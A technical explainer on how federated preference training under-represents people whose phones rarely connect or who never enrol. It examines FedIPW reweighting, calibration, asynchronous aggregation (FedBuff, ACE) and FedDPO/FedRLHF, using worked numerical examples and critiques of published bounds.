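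Researchers could test directly whether people's preferences vary with their phones and connections by asking a paid panel about all three. They would need to recruit some of the panel offline, since people who rarely connect are also unlikely to fill in an online survey.

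## FedIPW: correcting for people who never enrol or rarely take part

If people with slow or rarely connected phones want different answers from everyone else, a developer can try to compensate by giving more weight to the few whose feedback arrives. Pollsters do this routinely. If young men answer the phone half as often as other people, each one who answers counts double. Statisticians call the technique inverse-probability weighting, because each response gets a weight of one divided by the chance of receiving it. *Who Trains Matters* (Morishita, 2026) applied it to federated learning under the name FedIPW. Earlier corrections mostly dealt with enrolled phones that miss rounds, whereas FedIPW also tries to correct for people who never enrol.

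### Two hurdles before an update counts

If e is a client's chance of enrolling and t is an enrolled client's chance of taking part in a round, its inclusion probability is

c = e × t

Morishita estimates the chance of enrolling and the chance of taking part separately because they arise at different times. A phone's connection record from last week can help predict whether it will take part tonight, but it can't have influenced the owner's earlier decision at sign-up. A single model of both steps might treat the record as if it had influenced that decision.

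Suppose the developer wants each of N people to count equally, so the goal is to minimize the average of their losses, (1/N) Σ F_i. The server takes a plain average of whatever updates arrive. Client i is present in a fraction c_i of rounds, so over many rounds the training approximately minimizes

Σ c_i F_i / Σ c_i

This is the objective of the participants, and it matches the population's only if inclusion is unrelated to what people want.

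In a hypothetical population of 1,000 people, 200 hold a minority view. Half of them enrol and then take part in 20% of rounds, which gives 20 updates in a typical round. Of the other 800, 90% enrol and then take part in half of the rounds, which gives 360. The minority is 20% of the population but supplies only 5.3% of the updates.

FedIPW divides each update u_i by the client's inclusion probability before adding it up:

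combined update = (1/N) Σ u_i / c_i, summed over the clients present

A minority client has an inclusion probability of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 and so gets a weight of 10. A majority client has an inclusion probability of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and gets a weight of 2.2. With these weights, the 20 minority updates represent 200 people and the 360 majority updates represent 800.

| Correction | Weight of a minority update | Weight of a majority update | Minority's share |
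|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 5.3% |
| Participation only | 5 | 2 | 12.2% |
| Enrolment and participation | 10 | 2.2 | 20% |

This correction works because the client's update arrives with probability c_i and then contributes u_i / c_i. Otherwise the client contributes nothing. Its average contribution is therefore c_i × u_i / c_i = u_i, the same as if it had always been present. In practice, the server knows only how often updates arrive from clients with certain recorded characteristics, such as phone type and region. The correction then works only if, among clients with the same characteristics, those who are present send the same updates, on average, as those who are absent would have sent.

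Restoring the minority's share doesn't guarantee that its preferred answer will appear often, because tuning can still turn 20% of the preferences into almost none of the answers. The correction matters more when the larger group takes part less. If 55% of people want answer A but are half as likely to be included as the rest, A gets only 38% of the uncorrected weight, so the correction changes which answer wins.

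### What the large weights cost

Weighting one update to stand for ten people also multiplies its peculiarities by ten. In the example, the number of minority clients in a round varies by about 4 on either side of 20, so at a weight of 10 the group's total weight varies by about 40 on either side of the correct 200. According to a standard survey formula, (Σw)² / Σw², 1,000 updates with these weights are about as informative as 700 with equal weights. The problem is worse in small populations, because with 50 people instead of 1,000, only about five minority members enrol, and in a third of rounds none of them takes part.

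Noise in participation averages out over training, but noise in enrolment doesn't, because people enrol only once. If 93 members of the minority happen to enrol instead of the expected 100, the group's share will average about 19% however long training lasts. Morishita's convergence proof leaves this error out because it treats inclusion as a fresh draw in every round. The error hardly matters with millions of phones, but it could matter a good deal when the clients are a few dozen organisations.

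Engineers of recommendation systems have long used these weights. *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025) describes high variance and dependence on accurate probabilities as the main difficulties, and mentions clipping, or capping the weights, as one response. Clipping preserves precision but reduces the influence of the people the weights are meant to help. In the example, a cap of 5 would make 1,000 updates about as informative as 936 equally weighted ones, but the minority's share would fall to 11.1%, which is lower than with no correction for enrolment.

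A system can also even out participation without estimating anything, by making each client wait a minimum number of rounds before taking part again. *Debiasing Federated Learning with Correlated Client Participation* (2024) found, in theory and in simulations with images of handwritten digits, that longer waits reduce the bias. Without this rule, a phone that is always available takes part five times as often as one available in a fifth of rounds. If both must sit out eight rounds after each turn, the first takes part every 9 rounds on average and the second every 13, so the ratio falls from 5 to about 1.4. The rule does not correct for people who never enrolled.

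### Why more rounds don't remove the error

The estimated probabilities will always be somewhat wrong. Let ε be the largest relative error in any client's weight. Morishita proved that after R rounds the model's expected loss on the whole population exceeds the best possible loss by at most roughly

V/(μR) + h₀ · exp(−kR) + ε²G²/μ

The first term comes from random noise, V, and shrinks as the rounds accumulate. The second comes from the starting error, h₀, and decays quickly at a rate k. The third doesn't depend on the number of rounds, R, but on the weight error ε, how strongly the clients pull the model in different directions (G), and the curvature μ, which measures how steeply the loss rises away from the best model.

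An example with two clients shows where this floor comes from. One client's loss is lowest when a parameter θ equals 1, the other's when it equals −1, and both losses have curvature 1. If the clients count equally, the average loss is lowest at θ = 0. If the first instead gets a weight of 1.1 and the second 0.9, training settles at 0.1, where the average loss is 0.005 above its minimum. Further rounds only bring θ closer to 0.1. With weights of 1.3 and 0.7, training settles at 0.3 and the excess is 0.045, so tripling the weight error makes the excess nine times as large. If both clients' losses were lowest at the same θ, wrong weights would cause no excess loss.

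Correcting only for participation leaves the weights wrong by a factor of the enrolment rate. Morishita's formula for this error sets ε to the largest value of 1 − e across clients, which can overstate the problem. If everyone enrols at a rate of 50%, the formula gives an error of 0.5, but every update counts half as much, which slows training as a smaller step size would and doesn't move the optimum. The bias comes from differences between enrolment rates. In the earlier example, halving both rates, to 25% and 45%, would leave the minority's share after a participation-only correction at 12.2%. A service that enrols few people, but evenly, can therefore have less bias than one that enrols nearly everybody except a particular group.

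The theorem covers only fairly small weight errors and bowl-shaped losses with a single lowest point, which neural networks don't have. The cause of the floor doesn't depend on that shape, since training with the wrong weights optimizes the wrong objective in any model. But the formula can't predict how large the damage would be in a language model.

### The simulated test

Morishita tested FedIPW on simulated clients that jointly trained a logistic regression, a simple model that predicts a yes-or-no outcome. The same recorded characteristics influenced each client's data, enrolment and participation. With a model this simple, researchers can calculate the best solution for the whole population and measure how far each method ends up from it.

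Plain FedAvg levelled off at a clearly higher population loss. Correcting only for participation removed part of the gap, and FedIPW came close to an idealized version that used the true probabilities. As the simulated enrolment bias grew stronger, the participation-only method moved further from the target while FedIPW stayed near it. Morishita plotted these results as curves without stating the size of the gaps. The test confirms the algebra, but the conditions were favourable because the server could see the characteristics that drove enrolment, whereas a real developer would have to guess which ones matter.

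### Matching known population totals

To estimate enrolment chances, FedIPW needs the characteristics of individual people who did not enrol, which few developers have. But developers may know totals, such as the share of the population with old phones or the share in each region. Morishita's fallback, calibration, weights the enrolled clients so that their totals match the population's. If old phones make up 40% of the population but 20% of the enrolled clients, each old phone counts double and each newer one counts 0.75. The server then corrects for participation as before.

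In the simulation, calibration with exact totals closed much of the gap that the participation-only method left. Its benefit shrank as the totals became less accurate, and the correction became unreliable when they were very noisy.

Calibration corrects only the bias that the chosen totals explain. Suppose that 50% of people with old phones enrol and 90% of people with new ones, and that a minority makes up 20% of the population, including 30% of old-phone owners and 13% of new-phone owners. If the phone is the only reason for unequal enrolment, the minority makes up 17.8% of enrolled clients, and matching the phone totals brings it back to 20%. Now suppose that members of the minority also distrust the company and are half as likely to agree to training as other people with the same phone. The minority then makes up 9.8% of enrolled clients, and matching the phone totals raises this only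 to 11.3%, little more than half its true share.

Weighted surveys have failed in a similar way. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compared two surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in India in 2021 with the official record. The larger one had a typical sample of 25,000 but did not draw respondents at random. Even after weighting, it overestimated uptake, with an average error of 37%. A designed survey with a typical sample of 2,700 had an average error of 14%. Yet the larger survey had narrower margins of error. A preference system with millions of phones could have the same problem. Its developer could check for it with a small, carefully recruited panel that includes people who never enrolled.

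### People whom no weight can reach

Every formula so far divides by the inclusion probability, so everyone must have some chance of being included. People have no chance if their phones have too little memory or always finish too late.

A developer can let others stand in for people who can't enrol, for example by giving extra weight to owners of the oldest phones that still qualify. This assumes that owners of phones too old to qualify want the same things, and the training data can't confirm it. Calibration also can't correct for a language that nobody enrolled speaks, because no choice of weights will make the enrolled group match the number of speakers in the population.

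The server also needs enough information about each client to choose its weight. For participation, the most useful information is how often the phone has connected before, and Morishita lists the recent participation rate among the characteristics a server could use. But a server on a large phone network may be unable to identify returning phones, and would then have to estimate each phone's chance of participating from coarser information such as its model and region.

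### When the preference itself keeps people away

FedIPW assumes that, once the server has accounted for the recorded characteristics, a person's preference does not affect whether they take part. This is its hardest assumption to satisfy, because people who dislike a model's answers may not want to help train it.

*FLOSS* (Goetze, Felten and colleagues, 2025) treats both opt-outs and stragglers as missing data. It shows that adding more devices doesn't help when absence depends on the data, because the model only gets closer to the best fit for people who respond. In the example at the start of this section, the minority would stay at 5.3% without correction, even with a million people instead of a thousand.

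The method addresses this problem by periodically asking users to rate their satisfaction with the model. This relies on the assumption that what people do with the model affects their willingness to share only through their satisfaction. People who opt out may not give a rating either, so satisfaction is itself partly missing. To estimate its effect, the method needs a "shadow variable", a recorded fact that is related to satisfaction but has no separate influence on whether someone responds. It then searches for response probabilities that make the reweighted responders match the server's data on everyone who signed up. This resembles calibration, except that the weights can also depend on satisfaction. The server applies the weights by picking devices with low response probabilities more often, rather than by multiplying their updates.

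Goetze and colleagues suggest processing power as a possible shadow variable, since it may affect what people do on a phone, while whether the phone can connect depends on the network hardware. That could work for opt-outs, but it looks like a poor choice for stragglers, because a shadow variable mustn't affect response directly and slow processors directly cause missed deadlines. The method also starts from a list of everyone who signed up for the service, so it can't correct for people who never signed up.

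In a small simulation with a yes-or-no prediction task, accuracy fell when clients opted out and stayed lower as the number of clients grew. With the correction, accuracy approached that of training without opt-outs. As in Morishita's test, the simulated clients behaved as the method assumed.

Participation can also change in response to the model. *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (2025) models clients as joining only if the expected benefit, which depends on who else contributes, exceeds a personal threshold. It assumes that all clients gain equally from a given level of participation, so it doesn't describe a minority leaving on its own. But if a badly served group did start to leave, weights based on its past participation would be too low. If the minority's participation drops from 20% to 10% of rounds while the server still uses a weight of 10, the group's share falls from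 20% to 11%, and the model gets worse for those who remain.

### Selection that leaves no trace in the data

Imagine 1,000 people with the same phone, region and age. Asked once whether they will share their feedback, 300 agree. Among those 300, 60 prefer answer A and 240 prefer B. Two very different populations could produce this result:

- 200 people prefer A and 800 prefer B, and 30% of each group agree to share.
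- 600 people prefer A and 400 prefer B, but only 10% of the first group agree, compared with 60% of the second.

FedIPW would receive the same enrolment rate and the same updates in both cases. It would give all 300 people a weight of 3.3 and estimate that 20% of the population prefers A, even though a majority does in the second population.

Kuruzov, Vishovan and colleagues (2026), in *Asking the Crowd the Right Question*, proved a general result of this kind. They treat each client's loss as a common truth plus an individual distortion, as when hospitals measure the same disease with differently calibrated scanners. If the distortions average to zero, the crowd is centred on the truth. If a random subset of clients reports in each round, the server can still estimate how large each client's distortion is. But suppose that a client's own distortion affects whether it reports, so that those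 who do report share a shift s. Client i's distortion is then s + d_i, where the individual parts d_i average to zero. For any weights w_i that sum to one,

Σ w_i (s + d_i) = s + Σ w_i d_i

Weighting leaves the full shared shift in place. The individual parts could cancel it by chance, but the server can't choose weights to make this happen, because a crowd with a shared shift produces exactly the same training data as an unshifted crowd around a different truth.

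Preferences on a contested pair don't have a common truth, so this model doesn't fit them closely. Its impossibility result still applies, in that agreement among the people who take part is no evidence about those who stay away. The weighting method that Kuruzov and colleagues propose carries over much less well, because it reduces the weight of clients that persistently deviate from the rest. That makes sense for a miscalibrated scanner but would penalize a minority for holding its view. They recommend a check that restores equal weights when many clients' deviations point the same way, as they probably would in a population split into two camps.

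Repeated participation is easier to correct for than a single decision to enrol. If a server can recognize returning phones, it can record that one connects in 10% of rounds and another in 60%, and give the first more weight without knowing why they differ. A phone that never enrols leaves no such record, so a developer has to ask its owner for information some other way. That helps only if the people whose views are missing don't refuse this request too.

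### How much of this applies to language models

Morishita, Goetze and colleagues, and Kuruzov and colleagues did not train language models on people's preferences, but *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* applies causal reasoning to reward models. It lists differences between users among the factors that can cause errors in these models, and contrasts the assumptions needed for reliable generalization with how developers usually collect preferences.

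An experiment in *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation* (2025) comes closer. It hid some human ratings of messages, with a probability that depended on each message's content, role in the conversation and language. Averaging the remaining ratings gave a biased result, with a confidence interval that missed the true average. A "doubly robust" correction, which combines weighting with a prediction of the missing ratings, gave an estimate nearer the true average. This kind of correction works if either part is accurate. However, the experiment concerned evaluation, not training, and the correction was given the factors that determined which ratings were hidden.

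The closest evidence for reward models comes from Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*. They studied signals such as copying an answer. People may often copy factual answers but rarely copy casual conversation, however much they like it. The researchers used three fully labelled public datasets to simulate users who reacted to only some of the answers they liked. Their method corrects for which answers attract a reaction, not which people react, and they tested it with all the data stored in one place.

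Plain inverse-probability weighting gave mixed results, as measured by R², the share of the variation in true preferences that the reward model could predict. Compared with no correction, weighting raised R² from 0.55 to 0.59 on a safety dataset, left it at about 0.15 on a general one, and lowered it from 0.12 to 0.06 on HelpSteer, a dataset of helpfulness ratings. Wang and colleagues did better with a method that also estimates how likely a user is to have liked an answer without saying so, reaching 0.79, 0.52 and 0.31 on the same three datasets.

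They say the results are weak because plain weighting still treats silence as dislike. FedIPW doesn't do this with absent clients, since they add nothing to the update and so don't count as votes against any answer. But if a participating phone turns its owner's unclicked answers into negative examples before training, FedIPW gives those mistakes the same weight as everything else the phone sends.

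## Asynchronous training: accepting late updates from intermittently connected devices

Reweighting tries to compensate for updates that never arrived. A server can also lose fewer updates by dropping the deadline and accepting each one whenever it arrives. Slow phones then contribute to the model, which over-selection often prevents, but they don't automatically have as much influence as fast ones.

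### A buffer in place of a deadline

Nguyen, Rabbat and colleagues (2021), in *Federated Learning with Buffered Asynchronous Aggregation*, described FedBuff, an asynchronous method that Meta has run on millions of phones. It has no rounds:

1. The server keeps a fixed number of phones training at once, say 1,000. Each phone downloads the current version of the model when it starts.
2. A phone trains on its own data and sends back the change it made, however long that takes. The server then starts another phone on the current version.
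3. The server adds each change to a buffer.
4. When the buffer holds K changes, the server averages them, applies the result to the model and empties the buffer. This creates the next version. K = 10 worked well in all of the paper's tests.

An update's staleness, τ, is the number of new versions the server has created since the phone downloaded its copy. If a phone downloads version 40 and its update arrives when the server is on version 43, the staleness is 3. The update was computed for version 40 and may suit version 43 less well, so FedBuff multiplies it by 1/√(1 + τ), which is one half here. The buffer also helps privacy, because secure hardware or cryptography can add up the K updates without revealing any single one to the server.

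Saving time is a weak reason to discard slow phones' updates, because accepting them late need not slow training down. In simulations, training in rounds with over-selection, which discards the slowest phones' updates, took 25% longer than FedBuff to reach the same accuracy on photos of celebrities and 41% longer on the sentiment of tweets, even though it had 1,300 phones working at once and FedBuff had 1,000.

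### Getting in without getting equal weight

Nguyen and colleagues also found that FedBuff kept the slow, data-rich clients that over-selection drops, and concluded that it adds no selection bias. This is true in the simulation, where the server decides which clients start training. If the server picks phones at random, a slow phone starts about as often as a fast one, and each start eventually produces one update.

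When devices report at their own pace, those that report less often supply a smaller share of the updates. If half of the clients report every hour and the other half every four hours, a fast client sends four updates for each one from a slow client, so the slow half supplies 20% of the updates. If the server also halves the weight of the slow updates because they are stale, while the fast ones arrive fresh and keep full weight, the slow half's share of the total weight falls to 0.5/4.5, or 11%.

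The result is much the same if the fast updates are somewhat stale too. Staleness grows roughly in proportion to the time a client takes, so an update that takes four times as long still ends up with about half the weight. For two groups of equal size, one of which takes k times as long as the other, the slower group's share is roughly

1 / (1 + k^1.5)

With k = 4 this gives 11%. For clients that need a day where others need an hour, it gives less than 1%.

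However, the discount penalizes devices for taking a long time to return an update, not for connecting rarely. A phone that connects every four hours but downloads, trains and uploads within ten minutes sends a fairly fresh update, so its group keeps close to the full 20%. A phone that downloads the model in the evening, loses its connection and uploads the next morning loses influence both because it sends fewer updates and because each one is discounted.

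### Keeping everyone's latest gradient

Chang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Participation Imbalance Bias in Asynchronous Federated Learning*, set out to remove this imbalance. They work with gradients. A client's gradient is the direction in which changing the model's parameters would raise that client's loss fastest, so training moves the opposite way. Ideally the server would use the average of all clients' gradients at the current version. What it actually uses differs from this ideal by

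error = noise + bias + delay

Noise arises because each client computes its gradient from a random sample of its data. Bias arises when an update includes only some of the clients, and delay arises when clients compute gradients on old versions of the model. Bias and delay make each other worse. While a slow client is working, the fast ones keep updating the model to fit their own data, so the slow client's gradient is further out of date when it arrives. Chang and colleagues call this "heterogeneity amplification".

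They treat noise and delay as inherent to asynchronous training and bias as a design choice. Their method, ACE, has the server store the latest gradient g from each of the n clients. Whenever a client reports, the server replaces that client's stored gradient and moves the model using the average of all n:

u = (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n

When a client rarely reports, its last gradient stays in the average. This gives the slow half of the clients 50% of the weight instead of 20%.

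The effect appears in the FedIPW example, where the first client's loss is lowest at θ = 1 and the second's at θ = −1. If the first client reports four times as often as the second and the steps are small, ordinary asynchronous training settles near θ = 0.6, or near 0.78 with the staleness discount. ACE settles at 0, the best compromise when both clients count equally.

ACE stores a gradient for every client, which takes a lot of space. In Ye and colleagues' work, each client's update had 4.2 million parameters, or about 17 MB, so a million clients would need 17 TB. Chang and colleagues found that storing gradients at 8-bit precision barely changed accuracy, and they also give a version in which each client stores its own last gradient and sends only the difference. Privacy looks like the harder problem. ACE changes the model after every single update, and Nguyen and colleagues point out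 that such a server can't hide the update among others. ACE also needs a gradient from every client at the start. It therefore suits a few hundred organisations better than a network of anonymous phones.

### What a limit on age does

Stored gradients can become very old, so a variant called ACED averages only those within a set age. A client whose gradient is too old rejoins the average when it sends a new one.

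The limit can bring the imbalance back. The published algorithm creates a new version after every report, so with a limit of 10 versions, the average includes at most the last 11 clients to report. If 50 clients report hourly and 50 report every four hours, the server creates 250 versions between two reports from the same slow client. The slow clients then fall back to about 20% of the weight with a limit of 50 and get a third with a limit of 125. They reach half only when the limit is about 250.

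Chang and colleagues tested both methods on simulated clients. In one test the clients trained DistilBERT, a language model with 67 million parameters, to sort newsgroup posts into 20 topics. (The paper gives the number of clients as 100 in one place and 20 in another.)

| Method | Accuracy, clients with very different topics | Accuracy, clients with similar topics |
|---|---|---|
| One client's update at a time | 49.3% | 62.2% |
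| FedBuff | 55.7% | 68.1% |
| ACED, limit of 50 versions | 63.1% | 72.6% |
| ACE | 63.7% | 73.1% |

ACE's accuracy was 8 points higher than FedBuff's when the clients' data differed a lot, and 5 points higher when the data were similar. Unequal participation does little harm among similar clients, so much of ACE's advantage probably comes from elsewhere, such as averaging out noise over more clients. Accuracy was measured on one shared test set, so the figures don't measure how much the model improved for the slow clients.

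### Clients who never come back

In another test, up to 70% of 100 simulated clients dropped out halfway through training on images. ACED, with a limit of 10 versions, kept its accuracy better than ACE, which continued to average in the missing clients' last gradients. Limits between 10 and 50 worked about equally well. A limit of 1 left too few clients in the average, and limits of 100 or more let in too many stale gradients.

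Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well the model serves people who have left. Suppose the client that prefers θ = −1 leaves for good when the model is at 0.5. Its gradient at that moment is 1.5, and ACE keeps applying it at full strength however far the model moves. The remaining client prefers θ = 1 and has gradient θ − 1, so the two gradients cancel at θ = −0.5. The model ends up closer to what the absent client wanted than to what the active one wants. If the client had left when the model was at −0.5, the model would have ended at 0.5 and favoured the active client. The outcome is fair only if the client leaves when the model is at 0.

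If the server deletes the old gradient, as ACED does, the model goes to θ = 1 and the absent client has no influence at all. Chang and colleagues describe this second bias as manageable. Their bound on ACED's error includes a term proportional to the average, over all updates, of

(1 − n_t/n)²

where n_t is the number of clients in update t. They label the term as vanishing with longer training. That holds if absences are temporary and become rare. If 20 of 100 clients leave permanently, every later update contributes 0.04 and the average stays near 0.04 however long training lasts.

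So both options leave a lasting bias, because neither provides information about what the absent clients would want from the current model. A developer could give more weight to remaining clients who resemble the absent ones, but this requires the same untestable assumption that FedIPW requires about people who never enrolled.

### Clients who are absent together

Phones mostly charge at night, so those in one time zone tend to connect and disconnect at similar times. In *Overcoming Challenges of Partial Client Participation in Federated Learning*, Sen, Aparna and colleagues (2025) warn that clients in such a group may also hold similar data, and that accuracy can fluctuate as one group replaces another.

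Suppose the two clients above are two groups of phones. One group trains for 12 rounds by day and the other for 12 rounds by night, and each round moves the model a tenth of the way towards the active group's preferred value. Over a year the groups have equal weight, but the model swings between 0.56 and −0.56 every day, so the final version depends on the time of day the developer stops training. Moving only a hundredth of the way per round narrows the swing to 0.06 either side of zero, but slows training.

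Smaller steps can't help if one group is also available more often. *Debiasing Federated Learning with Correlated Client Participation* proves that FedAvg then has a lasting error, like the one that wrong weights cause in FedIPW.

The paper's correction relies on counting. Each client records how many times it has taken part and multiplies its training steps by

average number of turns per client / its own number of turns

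With 200 phones and 10 taking part in each round, the average after 1,000 rounds is 50 turns per phone. A phone that has had 20 turns multiplies its steps by 2.5, and one that has had 100 halves them. This is a form of inverse-probability weighting, but each phone counts its own turns, so the server doesn't have to recognize returning phones. The multiplier can become extreme. A phone that gets its first turn in round 1,000 would take steps 50 times the normal size.

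In the simulations, 100 clients formed 20 groups whose members always took part together. Without a waiting rule, the most available group would have trained in about 46% of rounds and the least available in 0.5%. With the correction, training on artificial data and on handwritten digits reached the same loss as it would have if the server had drawn clients uniformly. The proof models the dependence created when clients must wait between turns, but it excludes groups that alternate in a fixed cycle, so it does not fully cover the night-time charging that motivates it.

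### What carries over to preferences

The experiments on FedBuff, ACE and the counting correction used images, artificial data and text classification. *AlignFed* (2026) moved closer to chatbots by comparing asynchronous methods, including FedBuff variants, on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. But its simulated clients held maths problems, coding tasks and written instructions, not choices between two answers.

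Staleness is the only part of this problem that researchers have tested on preference data. *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* (Jiang, 2026) used DPO to train an 82-million-parameter language model with five simulated clients, each holding 120 preference pairs. After 80 rounds, a measure of how far training was from converging was about 0.30 with no delay, 0.70 when clients could work from models up to two rounds old, and 0.72 when the models could be up to five rounds old. In Jiang's theorem, the upper bound on the error grows in proportion to the maximum delay, but in the experiment nearly all of the increase came with the first two rounds of delay. The experiment did not measure whose preferences lost weight.

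Under DPO, clients on opposite sides of a contested pair can pull the model in opposite directions. *Vision Paper* (2026) concludes that averaging their updates produces a model that satisfies no client well. That is plausible when both sides have similar weight, but when one side reports four times as often, the model can satisfy that side very well.

In a population split evenly between answers A and B, suppose the hourly clients prefer A and the four-hourly clients prefer B. If both groups had equal weight, a model that started out giving each answer half the time would continue to do so. But the hourly clients send 80% of the updates, so the optimum has odds of 4^(1/β) to 1 for A, where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. The odds are 4 to 1 when β is 1 and about a million to 1 when β is 0.1. The staleness discount raises the 4 in the formula to 8.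 Real training stops well short of these odds, but half the population could still see its preferred answer almost disappear because its devices report less often.

The result on permanent drop-outs also carries over, since it requires only that a stored gradient stay fixed while the model changes. ACE's accuracy gains and the recommended age limits don't carry over, because they depend on the data and the model.

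## FedDPO and FedRLHF: averaging the clients' models

The server has to combine updates from people who want different things. FedAvg takes a weighted average of these updates. FedDPO and FedRLHF apply almost the same rule to preference training, and differ mainly in what each client trains on and how much weight its model gets.

### FedDPO: weight by number of comparisons

Ye and colleagues gave the name FedDPO to training with the DPO loss in OpenFedLLM. As in the original FedAvg, each client's weight in the average is its share of the comparisons held by that round's clients. Drawing only a few clients per round therefore favours the smaller ones. Suppose one client holds 500 comparisons, four others hold 100 each, and two of the five take part in each round. The large client has 56% of the data, but it appears in two rounds out of five and gets 83% of the weight when it does, so its average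 weight is only 33%.

The way FedDPO stores what a client has learned can put small groups at a disadvantage. To save space, FedDPO represents each piece it adds to the frozen model as a product of two small matrices, A and B, and the server averages the A's and the B's separately. Suppose A and B are single numbers, and one client in ten moves both from 0 to 1 while the others leave them at 0. The average of the ten products is 0.1, but the product of the two averages is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. In practice one of the matrices starts from random values instead of zero, which makes the loss smaller, but a change that few clients make can still end up smaller than their share of the weight would make it.

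Ye and colleagues tested FedDPO by cutting public preference datasets at random into five parts, one for each simulated client. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality, the original model scored 4.05, a model trained on one client's data 4.35 and FedDPO 4.52. On a dataset that included harmlessness, the share of harmful requests the model refused rose from 16% to 31% with one client's data and to 39% with FedDPO. These gains show the value of more data. They say little about disagreement, because a random split gives every client roughly the same mix of opinions. Ye and colleagues leave conflicting values as an open problem and suggest sorting clients into like-minded groups, each with its own model. (Wu and colleagues later used FedDPO as a comparison for FedBiscuit, their voting method.)

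### FedRLHF: equal weights on paper

Fan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *FedRLHF*, keep the reinforcement learning that DPO avoids. Clients react to what the model produces during training instead of drawing on stored comparisons. One round has four steps:

1. The server sends the current model to all K clients.
2. Each client's copy produces outputs, and the client collects feedback on them.
3. The client trains its copy for τ steps to raise the reward R_k = R_k⁰ + λH_k. Here R_k⁰ is a standard reward, such as fluency, H_k is the client's own feedback, and λ sets how much the feedback matters.
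4. The server adds up the K changes, divides by K and applies the result to the model.

Every client counts equally in this algorithm, however much feedback it gives. But when Fan and colleagues tested it on film ratings from the MovieLens dataset, they weighted clients by their number of examples, so a user with 500 ratings would count 25 times as much as one with 20. The researchers also used Q-learning instead of the type of reinforcement learning that their theorems assume. The theorems therefore describe a different system from the one they tested.

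### What the convergence bound promises

Let J be the average reward over all clients, θ* the best possible model and θ₀ the starting one. Fan and colleagues state that after T rounds the expected shortfall of the trained model is at most

(L/(μT)) · [J(θ*) − J(θ₀)] + (G² + σ²)/(2μK) + (L/μ) · λH_max

The first term comes from the starting shortfall and shrinks with more rounds. L measures how abruptly the gradients can change, and μ measures how steep the reward remains while the model is far from the best one. The second term depends on the size of the gradients, G, and their random noise, σ. It shrinks as more clients join.

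The third term depends on the largest possible feedback, H_max, and training does not reduce it. Oddly, J already includes the feedback, but the proof also subtracts λH_max from each round's progress as a worst case. People's opinions are therefore treated as both part of the goal and a source of error. Suppose L/μ is 10 and feedback lies between −1 and 1. The proof allots a third of the allowed shortfall to feedback, so to guarantee a shortfall of at most 0.1, λ can be no larger than about 0.003, which means the theorem guarantees a good result only when feedback has very little weight.

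The second term looks too optimistic. While clients train separately, their copies of the model drift away from the shared one. The proof drops the term for this drift by assuming that the training steps are small, but then chooses a step size of 1/(Lτ), so the τ steps together are not small. The dropped term doesn't shrink as more clients join.

Even if this bound had no flaws, it wouldn't guarantee anything for an individual client, because J is an average across clients. If nine clients each gain 0.2 and a tenth loses 1, J rises by 0.08. The bound also doesn't cover phones that miss some rounds, because the algorithm has every client take part in every round.

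### The price of personalization

Fan and colleagues also relate the shared model to the versions that clients adapt for themselves. They define client k's personalization score, P_k, as the average KL divergence between its own version and the shared model. If everyone uses the shared model, the average standard reward is at least

(1/K) Σ J_k⁰(π_k) − C · (1/K) Σ √P_k, with C = 2√2 · R_total / (1 − γ)²

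J_k⁰(π_k) is the standard reward that client k gets from its own version of the model, π_k, R_total is the largest possible reward for one step, and γ sets how much later steps count. Roughly, if the shared model behaves almost like the personal versions, it can't be much worse than them.

The guarantee is weak unless the versions are nearly identical. With R_total = 1 and γ = 0.9, C is about 283, while total rewards can differ by at most 20. If all clients have similar scores, the inequality rules nothing out at these values once P_k exceeds 0.005. For a single step (γ = 0), that threshold is 0.5. The inequality's measure of global performance also excludes human feedback, so a shared model could do well on it while its users disliked the results.

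A companion theorem states that as λ grows, personalization increases in proportion to λ² and global performance falls in proportion to λ, but its proof establishes only upper limits on both changes. A developer therefore can't conclude that giving users' feedback more weight must make the shared model worse.

### Ten film fans and five review sites

For the film test, Fan and colleagues picked 10 MovieLens users at random and trained a small network to predict whether each would give a film at least four stars. A program generated the feedback from the users' real ratings with some noise added. Over five rounds, average accuracy rose from 62.9% to 77.7%.

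Results varied widely between users. The rank correlation between predicted and actual preferences ended at 0.61 for one user and 0.06, close to random, for another. Fan and colleagues suggest that sparse data or complex tastes may explain the low scores. They did not compare these users with models trained on their data alone, so the test can't show whether taking part helped them. The accuracy figures also conflict. The 77.7% is supposed to be the weighted average of the users' final accuracies, but those ranged from 55.5% to 75.3%.

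The film model's inputs also included the user's identity, which a chatbot may lack. The model could therefore learn that one person likes horror films and another doesn't, instead of a single preference for both. Averaging may have slowed this learning, though, because only one client trains the part of the network that represents a given user. If the server averages that part like the rest, a client with 2% of the weight keeps only 2% of what it learned about its user in each round.

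The second test used GPT-2, a language model with about 125 million parameters, and 50,000 IMDb film reviews divided among five simulated review sites. A sentiment classifier, used in place of human feedback, rewarded positive reviews. Sentiment made up between 10% and 90% of the reward's weight, depending on the site, and fluency made up the rest. In a single run, average reward rose from about 0.52 to 0.68 and overtook that of centralized training. All five sites rewarded positive reviews and differed only in how strongly, so the test was much easier than one that included a site rewarding negative reviews.

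### When training has converged but the clients still disagree

Disagreement has its own term in Jiang's analysis of distributed DPO. With S clients per round, E local steps each and R rounds, the average squared gradient of the overall loss F is at most

2(F₀ − F*)/(ηER) + 8Lηζ²/S + 16L²η²Eκ² + 16L²η²E²ζ²/S

Here η is the step size, ζ² is the random noise and κ² is the average squared distance between one client's gradient and the overall gradient. Adding participants reduces the two noise terms but not the κ² term, which shrinks only with smaller steps or fewer steps between averages. Jiang also states a worst-case lower limit proportional to Eκ²/S for any such algorithm. This limit can't be permanent, because by the first result the κ² term vanishes when the steps are sufficiently small.

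Jiang's small simulation supports the claim about participation. The remaining distance from convergence was about 0.56 with one client per round, 0.29 with three and 0.10 with five. The simulation barely tested disagreement between clients. Strong conflict should have meant that extra local steps worsened convergence, but raising the number from one to six improved it. Weighting clients by the size of their data made no difference because they all held the same amount.

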